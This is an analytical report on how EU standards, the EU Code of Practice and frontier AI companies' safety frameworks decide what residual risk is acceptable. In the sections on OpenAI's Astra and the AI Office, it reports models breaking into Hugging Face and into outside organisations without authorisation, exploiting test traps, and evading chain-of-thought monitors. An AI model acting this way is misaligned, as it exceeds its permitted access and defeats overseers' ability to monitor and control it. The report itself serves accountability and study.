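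Anita Prinzie pointed out in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems* that there was no method for deciding what residual risk to a fundamental right is acceptable. Her post, on the forum of the European standardisation platform StandICT.eu, gave the example of a student whom an AI system wrongly rejects. There is no table of acceptable wrongful rejections like the tables of permitted loads that bridge engineers use.

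JTC 21 has tried to help providers judge severity. A note to the definition says that severity need not be a number, so a provider can use grades such as "minor" and "serious". Annex C covers who has a legal duty to respect a right, how far the protection goes, and how to judge the extent of an interference. Some of this guidance may have moved there from the definitions. The companion draft of October 2025 quotes an earlier version of prEN 18228 in which severity took account of the strength of the harm, the number of people affected, whether the harm could be put right, and whether children were at risk. The definition in the May 2026 version omits these factors. They would suit the screening tool better than a single score, because they would prompt the company to ask whether a rejected applicant can have the decision reconsidered.

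The draft's definition of a vulnerable group can include people who depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood, and a person may belong to such a group temporarily, for example after losing a job. Many of the applicants would qualify. A company that took this definition seriously would examine outcomes for unemployed applicants separately from outcomes for those who already have a job.

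Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice in AI governance. That seems to describe what prEN 18228 can do for fundamental rights. The draft can make a company look for affected groups, test for unequal error rates and write down its reasons. Courts still decide whether a particular interference with those rights is lawful, and a low risk score shouldn't be taken to settle that question.

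### History and present status

Work on the draft began in April 2024, according to DIN's project page. Its public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments on a draft and vote on it, was due in February 2025. JTC 21 finished the text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, whose officials had said they would assess each requested standard before its enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, almost fifteen months late. Reaching this stage does not commit the Commission to citing the draft.

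National bodies set their own deadlines for comments. The Greek standards body closed its round on 30 June, and its Finnish counterpart, SFS (2026), on 9 July. Serbia's standards institute records a twelve-week ballot, which would end on 30 July, but also gives 6 July as the date of the next stage. The European vote therefore probably closed in July. Neither iTeh Standards nor DIN's project page gives the result. iTeh still lists the draft at the enquiry stage, with publication planned for 30 March 2027.

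Germany's public comment period came later, from 11 September to 11 November, probably because of translation. In May, DIN issued the draft only in English, then withdrew that edition and published one in German and English in September. If the European vote did close in July, a German trade union or small firm that waited for the translation could comment only after the countries had voted.

Late comments may matter less than they once did. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a measure to speed up the AI standards, which they called exceptional and temporary. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the usual formal vote, and JTC 21 then deals with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18228 passes this way, an objection that it sets no levels would not be dealt with until the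 second edition, by which time providers could already be using the first.

The companion draft on quality management, prEN 18286, failed its first enquiry, which ran from October 2025 to January 2026. It fell short on both the number of countries in favour and the share of population they represent, and it drew the 1,288 comments mentioned earlier. JTC 21's editor prepared responses, and the committee set aside five days in London in March to go through disputed points. A formal vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which gives 4 August as the publication date. On 19 October the Commission announced that it had cited the finished standard, EN 18286:2026, in the Official Journal, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

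A provider can therefore already gain a presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but not yet for its judgment that the residual risk is acceptable. The Commission cited EN 18286 eleven weeks after the standard's planned publication date. If prEN 18228 is published on its planned date and the Commission again takes eleven weeks to cite it, the maker of the screening tool will have a cited risk management standard in mid-June 2027, less than six months before the high-risk rules apply to it.

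## Frontier developers' own safety frameworks

A provider that follows JTC 21's draft chooses its own acceptable level of risk but has to follow steps written by a committee. The companies that build the most capable AI models choose the level and also write the steps themselves. A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on which risks from these models it will accept, and under what safeguards. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published their own.

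The frameworks cover a few extreme harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical systems. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If the screening tool ran on an OpenAI model, its 1,000 wrongful rejections a year would fall far short of that definition.

AI has not yet caused a disaster on this scale, so companies have no accident rate to measure, and most look instead at what a model can do. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's framework requires stronger safeguards. The company tests each new model and judges whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, the company judges whether its safeguards reduce the residual risk enough.

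### The case for letting developers decide

Developers have the models and the test results. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI gave the model the source code of a widely used web browser and told it to find a way to break into it. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had a working attack after 29 hours against a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and adapted it to the official release in another 12 hours. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run that test without the company's permission, because the model wasn't public.

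But a company can give outsiders enough access to learn much of what it knows. OpenAI let the security lab Irregular test Astra's hacking abilities, and gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. As with the screening tool, knowing the size of a risk doesn't determine how much of it other people should have to bear.

Developers can also keep up with the science better than legislators can. OpenAI first treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026. By September it had retired two tests it used for that rating, because models had become too good for the scores to be informative. A law that named a particular test would probably be out of date before it took effect. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, while JTC 21 is still working on prEN 18228 after more than two years.

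This is a good reason to keep particular tests out of legislation, but a weaker reason to keep out the acceptable level of risk. A legislature could set the maximum acceptable probability of a mass-casualty attack and leave the choice of tests to people who can change them quickly. The limit would still apply when a test became outdated.

The third argument is that outsiders can hold a company to what it has published. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses under the first version of its policy. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic has also given employees a way to report suspected breaches. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) cited the transparency and accountability of its decisions as one reason for the changes.

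Some of these promises now have legal weight. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. OpenAI meets this duty with a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as a public summary for the EU's Code of Practice. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said it included practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to a promise therefore needs to check which document contains it.

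Safety commitments also need to be specific. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies keep discretion at key decision points and that most have no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions. If a company promises only to make a risk small enough, and also decides what counts as small enough, outsiders will struggle to prove that it broke the promise.

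### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of the company's own goals, and rules for Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models.

The policy covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and AI that greatly speeds up research. It has two thresholds for weapons. Under Anthropic's February 2026 wording, a model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of a known kind. The higher threshold was for models that could significantly help a team with expert support and moderate resources to use novel weapons to cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic reworded this threshold in May to "better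 track the threat model of concern".

A model reaches the threshold for AI research if it can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After readers asked what this meant, Anthropic explained in April that AI's overall capabilities would have to improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. The difference could matter a great deal, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computer chips to run their experiments.

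For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic uses the safeguards it developed as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The planned safeguards included software that screens requests and answers in real time, slower checks for suspicious patterns, and tighter control over access to the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do, so crossing a threshold no longer automatically leads to a pause.

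The Risk Reports come closer than most frameworks to assessing overall residual risk. Anthropic says they quantify risk "across all our deployed models", which is useful because several models that are each fairly safe could together pose a larger danger. But the policy sets no maximum for the total risk.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the policy, make the main decisions. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and which can elect most of the board. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The trust can therefore make it harder to conceal a bad decision and could eventually replace directors who defended it, but these powers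 don't give it a vote on whether to release a particular model.

### OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold.

In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process through connected equipment without a person. In AI self-improvement, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

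OpenAI may not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, this requirement also applies during development, even if OpenAI plans no release. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced this version of the framework, OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The framework lists kinds of safeguards and evidence, such as tests of whether users can get around a model's refusals, but it does not specify how small the remaining chance of severe harm has to be.

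The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, accepts or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and only the board can reverse the chief executive's decision.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced it was rewriting its framework, but in September the company was still using the 2025 definition of Critical cyber ability. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

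### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, had levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation and for AI research. It also described an exploratory approach to models that might reason their way around human control.

A model would reach the manipulation level if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. The weapons and cyber levels also referred to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm is normally the probability of each outcome multiplied by its size. Google DeepMind did not specify a probability or a size, so two evaluators could use the same definition and disagree about whether a model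 met it.

Google DeepMind planned to test its models regularly and to set alert thresholds below the critical levels, to give staff time to prepare. This is sensible if abilities grow gradually, but it gives less protection if they jump. Once a model reached a critical level, the company called for security against theft, measured on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommended roughly the second level for weapons and cyberattacks, and the fourth for a model that could fully automate AI research.

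Before releasing a model that had reached a misuse level, staff also had to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Even a team that had installed every safeguard on a list would therefore have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. But the company's own governance bodies reviewed these cases. The previous version had named candidates for this role, all of them internal, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

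Google DeepMind aimed to tell the appropriate government authorities if a model posed a serious public safety risk that the safeguards did not address. The company's framework did not give those authorities a say in whether to release the model.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's February 2025 framework started from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and worked backwards to scenarios that could lead to them. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out such a scenario, Meta would stop development. If the model gave significant help but not enough to carry out the scenario, Meta would limit access and not release it. After applying safeguards, staff would reassess the residual risk, and senior leaders would decide.

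The word "uniquely" matters because Meta's model would not be the unique cause if a rival's model already gave the same help, even though it would still give attackers a second source.

xAI took a different approach in August 2025. It published what it called "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment, and two of them were numbers. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. They also had to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it appears to believe. xAI planned to name a "risk owner" within the company for each risk.

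### What the numbers limit

OpenAI's figures of thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars determine which harms count as severe, but they don't limit how likely those harms may be. Suppose two models could each help someone carry out an attack that kills 5,000 people, and OpenAI's staff estimate that the first adds a 1 in 100 chance of such an attack each year and the second a 1 in a million chance. The expected deaths are 50 a year for the first model and 0.005 for the second. Both attacks fit the definition of severe harm, so the definition doesn't settle whether the company should accept one model, both or neither.

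California's law sets a lower threshold for harm, covering incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in property damage. OpenAI's two frameworks therefore define the worst harms differently, and an incident with 200 deaths could count under one but not the other. Neither definition includes an acceptable probability of such harm.

Anthropic's threshold of doubling the pace of AI progress describes a capability that calls for more care, not an acceptable level of risk. A company could in principle accept a model well beyond that threshold if the safeguards were good enough.

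xAI's figures did limit how a model could behave. An outsider with the same test could check them, and a model that answered 8% of the restricted requests would have failed. This is a numeric threshold in the full sense, but it wasn't necessarily a strict one. If each attempt to get a forbidden answer had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 14 times would probably succeed at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and xAI could add other safeguards, but a low answer rate is clearly not the same as a low risk of an attack. The limit on dishonesty allowed a model to fail almost half the cases.

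OpenAI publishes similar measurements, but its framework doesn't set a figure that Astra had to reach. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests were deliberately difficult, so the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse shouldn't be compared with xAI's 5%.

| Company and version | What triggers stronger safeguards | Main numbers | Form of the test for residual risk | Who decides |
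|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Ability to help with weapons, commit sabotage or speed up research | Two years of AI progress in one | Procedural: Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical ability in three fields | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Procedural: risk "sufficiently minimized" | Chief executive or appointee; board can reverse |
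| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical Capability Levels | No numeric limit on risk | Procedural: safety case | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, February 2025 | Help with a catastrophic scenario | No numeric limit on risk | Procedural: review after safeguards | Senior leaders |
| xAI, August 2025 | Results on tests of misuse and honesty | Under 1 in 20 restricted requests answered; under 1 in 2 dishonest | Numeric for these two measures | The company, with a risk owner for each risk |

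### Anthropic's judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of two models it introduced that month, had not reached the higher weapons threshold. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower one.

The decision depended on the meaning of words such as "significantly" and on evidence that was bound to be indirect. A company can't ask volunteers to try making a new pathogen, so it has to use safer substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems or biological design tasks, and estimate what the scores would mean for a real team with bad intentions. Careful experts could reach different estimates from the same scores.

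Anthropic had admitted to a similar difficulty in February with its threshold for AI research. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold either, but wrote that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work. That was a good response because it gave readers something to examine besides Anthropic's conclusion.

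In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on AI companies' safety documents, agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. If ability rises a little with each release, a company can see the threshold coming and prepare. But if one model is far better than the last, reassuring results from the earlier model don't help, and the company may discover the jump only once the new model exists.

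A threshold also creates a sharp division where the risk may be gradual. If Mythos 5.2 was just below the threshold, it was almost as dangerous as a model just above it, but the policy would not call for the same response. Finding that a model has not crossed a threshold therefore does not show that its residual risk is acceptable. Anthropic's Risk Reports can reduce this problem because they cover models on both sides of the threshold.

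Nobody outside Anthropic had a vote under its policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask for an outside review, and Mowshowitz could publish an opinion, but the company had written the threshold, chosen the evidence and made the decision. It had also reworded the threshold six months earlier. The change may well have been an improvement, but anyone who doubted that had no independent body to ask.

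### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra

OpenAI's decision went the other way. It judged that its model had crossed the highest threshold in its framework, and released it.

The process started with GPT-6 Astra, when OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out a Critical level for cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with the same cybersecurity rating on 17 November, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

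A model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Besides the browser, OpenAI's experts tested Astra on the core of a hardened operating system. Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an unknown flaw into an attack that gave it full control.

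Outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used these results, along with the word "many" in its definition, to argue for a rating of High. It chose the stricter rating, which counts against the idea that companies always grade themselves leniently.

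Later evidence supported the rating. On 1 December the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no deliberately planted way in, but it also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

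#### What the rating allowed

OpenAI could still release a model rated Critical if it judged the risk sufficiently minimized. It said the safeguards had to cover both criminals using the model to attack well-defended systems and the model taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for.

The second danger had a precedent. During a test that summer, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It later built a simulation with traps similar to the opportunities in that incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to exploit the traps in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none.

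For Astra's release, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more attempts at misuse and added automatic monitoring that can stop a task. It limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate security work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. The stricter safeguards might therefore delay people outside the company, such as hospital staff trying to find flaws in their own network.

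There was also evidence against the safeguards. OpenAI's monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI disclosed in the system card that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in this reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI weighed this against Astra's better behaviour in other tests and concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It gave no estimate of the remaining risk in the post announcing this conclusion.

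A stricter-looking instruction in the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development but continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. By the time it confirmed that Astra was Critical, it had described the safeguards and judged them sufficient. This may have complied with the instruction, because OpenAI was not certain of the rating until then. But the instruction could hardly restrain a company that decided when the model became Critical, what the standard was and whether its safeguards met it.

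In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because it scored 78% on a test of fixing real bugs in the company's research. Eleven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model released by OpenAI to reach High. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the new model was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It had become less resistant to misuse in some areas, and OpenAI had adjusted its refusals to compensate. Mowshowitz credited the company for admitting the self-improvement rating, but did not expect the extra monitoring to be enough "if it mattered most".

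Under the framework, OpenAI could release both models. "Sufficiently minimize" does not require residual risk to fall, or even stay the same, from one model to the next. With a numeric threshold, OpenAI would have had to state whether GPT-6.2 Astra was closer to the limit than its predecessor, but it would still have had to estimate the risk, and might have done so poorly.

OpenAI's framework gave no outsider a vote on either release. Irregular and SecureBio contributed test results on GPT-6 Astra, and the board, which could have intervened, is part of OpenAI. The institute published its network test two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra was released. The companies and public services whose systems the models might attack had no part in either decision, although they would suffer most of the damage if OpenAI was wrong about the risk.

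## The EU Code of Practice, where the company proposes and a regulator checks

Under its own framework, OpenAI could release a model it had rated Critical without anyone else's agreement. In the EU, it must also explain such a decision to a regulator. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from abilities that only the most advanced models have. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting this duty. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a company writes its own criteria for accepting a systemic risk and justifies them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models.

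The chapter covers models, not the products people build with them. If the screening tool ran on a general-purpose model, the tool's maker would have to follow Article 9, and the Code would apply to the model's provider. One tool's 1,000 wrongful rejections would hardly count as a systemic risk, but a model that marked down applicants with career gaps in every hiring tool built on it might.

The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance but gains no presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard is unlikely to replace the Code soon. According to the European Parliament's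 *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

### Tiers, margins and the decision to proceed

Every company that signs the chapter must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. It then estimates the probability and severity of each risk, although the estimate can be a word such as "moderate".

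Commitment 4 of the Code covers the decision to accept these risks. The company first sets out levels of risk, called *systemic risk tiers*, in its framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. The company also outlines the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. For risks other than the four, it may use different criteria if tiers don't suit.

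The company must define at least one tier that its model has not yet reached, so it commits to that tier before it has a more dangerous product waiting for release. It can change the tier later, but it must record why and send the AI Office the new version.

In an invented example, a company tests its model on 100 laboratory problems in virology. It sets one tier at 60 correct answers and the next at 80, and the model solves 74. The company must then add a *safety margin* in case the model improves after the test, the test missed some of its ability, or people get around the safeguards. If earlier models solved up to ten more problems once users found better ways to prompt them, the company should plan for a score of 84 and apply the safeguards for the second tier. But the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so a less cautious company could add two points and stay in the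 first tier.

Requiring tiers to be measurable should rule out some vague promises. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives meaningful help to novices, which is measurable only once the company specifies which test results would count. But a measurable tier can still be lenient, as can the objective criteria in prEN 18228.

The company has to explain how it uses its tiers to judge each risk and the overall systemic risk, and why this ensures that both are acceptable. Reaching a tier doesn't make a risk unacceptable. The company may develop, release or use the model only if it concludes that both the individual risks and the overall risk are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or recall it as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. This applies to Anthropic too, even though its own policy no longer includes an automatic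 pause.

### What the company has to report

The company must approve its framework at least two weeks before it releases a model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The AI Office should therefore have the criteria no later than about a week before the release.

A second document, the Model Report, is due by the time of release. It contains:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
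- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether anyone outside it influenced the decision
- the company's risk estimates and test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

If the AI Office believes that a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. The company generally has to provide an update every six months for its most capable models. It must also update the report if a serious incident or something else materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk.

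A Model Report gives the AI Office more information than the public gets, and must include the kind of risk estimate that OpenAI left out of its announcement about GPT-6 Astra. Companies publish only summaries, where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The Code does not require a company to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, so serious examination of the report will usually begin when people are already using the model.

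### Whether the Code fixes a level

The Code does not fix an acceptable level for any systemic risk. Its glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that companies "use to decide" whether their risks are acceptable, so each company chooses its own. The Code's threshold is therefore procedural. It is more demanding than the one prEN 18228 appears to set, because companies must use measurable tiers and defend them to a regulator.

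The Code comes closest to a fixed minimum in its rules on model theft. A company must protect against, among others, a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros on the attack. An auditor could test a company's security against that description. But the description specifies the strength of the attacker, not an acceptable probability of theft, and the requirement doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

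In the Code, Samwald and colleagues also define "state of the art" more strictly than JTC 21 does, as the forefront of research, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. A company therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that its rivals use the same one. This definition helps determine how a company should measure a risk, but not how much of that risk it may accept.

The Code also lets a company skip otherwise required outside tests if its new model is about as safe as an older "safe reference model". A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This avoids needless repetition, but nobody had to judge the older model's risks under the Code, so the level of risk in models already on sale at that time can become the default.

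*GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, criticises the tiers for letting providers decide that some systemic risks are acceptable, and calls this a new category in the AI Act. Article 9(5) already uses the idea of acceptable risk for high-risk systems, so it isn't entirely new. But ALLAI is right that the provider makes the first decision and that the wording gives providers a lot of discretion.

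### Who is responsible inside the company

Measure 8.1 divides the work of managing systemic risk into four responsibilities. It also describes an arrangement that, if it is appropriate to the risks, the AI Office will presume to be good enough:

- *Oversight* means supervising how the company manages risk. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, does this.
- *Ownership* means managing the risks themselves and responding to serious incidents. This falls to executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research.
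- *Support and monitoring* includes carrying out risk assessments. It belongs to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- *Assurance* means checking whether the whole process is adequate and reporting to the board. The head of internal audit could do this, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

Separating ownership from monitoring is useful because a head of product who wants to release a model on time shouldn't be the only person assessing whether it is safe. But Measure 8.1 gives the chief risk officer no veto and doesn't specify which of these people makes the final decision to accept a risk. A company whose chief executive decides, as OpenAI's does, could therefore comply with it.

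The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, helps interpret these rules. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here". The report analyses the measure's wording, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the results into a checklist for providers. Companies have to describe in their frameworks how they divide responsibilities, so the AI Office could compare those descriptions with the checklist. The comparison would show whether a company had assigned every role, but not whether the people in those roles accepted too much risk.

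### Who wrote the Code

The cover of the Safety and Security chapter names nine chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they describe themselves as independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting. They led three working groups, while a fourth dealt with transparency and copyright. The chairs invited feedback on the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) through a survey, the working groups and separate workshops for model providers.

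*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl, reports that nearly 400 organisations took part in the process but only model providers could attend those workshops. US companies received fifteen of the invitations, nearly half. The other organisations, about 350 of them, joined large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on them but could not unmute themselves. Unnamed participants told the investigators that they were promised minutes of the provider workshops but never received them. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

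The Commission and the AI Office had not replied to the investigators by publication. Google had made the opposite complaint to the Commission in January 2025, that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. Google had a point about the numbers, but a place in a crowded online meeting gives a participant much less influence than a workshop with the people writing the text. The chairs had good reason to meet separately with the companies that would have to carry out the tests, but that doesn't explain why the other participants couldn't read the minutes.

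It is harder to show that this access changed the Code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. This suggests influence, although the chairs may have had their own reasons. The final text partly reversed this by including risks to fundamental rights, with discrimination as an example, among the five types of risk that every signatory must consider. ALLAI welcomed the change. But discrimination is not among the four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic, so the provider of a model used in hiring tools decides whether the discrimination the model may cause counts as a systemic risk.

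ALLAI also argues that the final decisions relied heavily on what companies were already doing. The tiers do closely resemble the capability thresholds in the companies' own frameworks. Lobbying could explain this, but the drafters also had few other models to work from.

### Who signed

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Microsoft also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on accepting risk, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

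Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Act still applies to Meta, and a provider that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it assesses and mitigates systemic risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses these alternatives. Meta could therefore face many of the same questions as signatories, but the AI Office can't hold it to the Code's commitment to define risk tiers.

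### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Model providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies. The Commission describes these talks in its public guidance as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and expected them to intensify after August 2026. If the talks aren't enough, the AI Office can demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

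The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and mitigate that risk. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than thirty providers, with one set covering safety and another covering copyright and transparency.

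The Commission's tone then hardened. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The requests concerned two incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. In one, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

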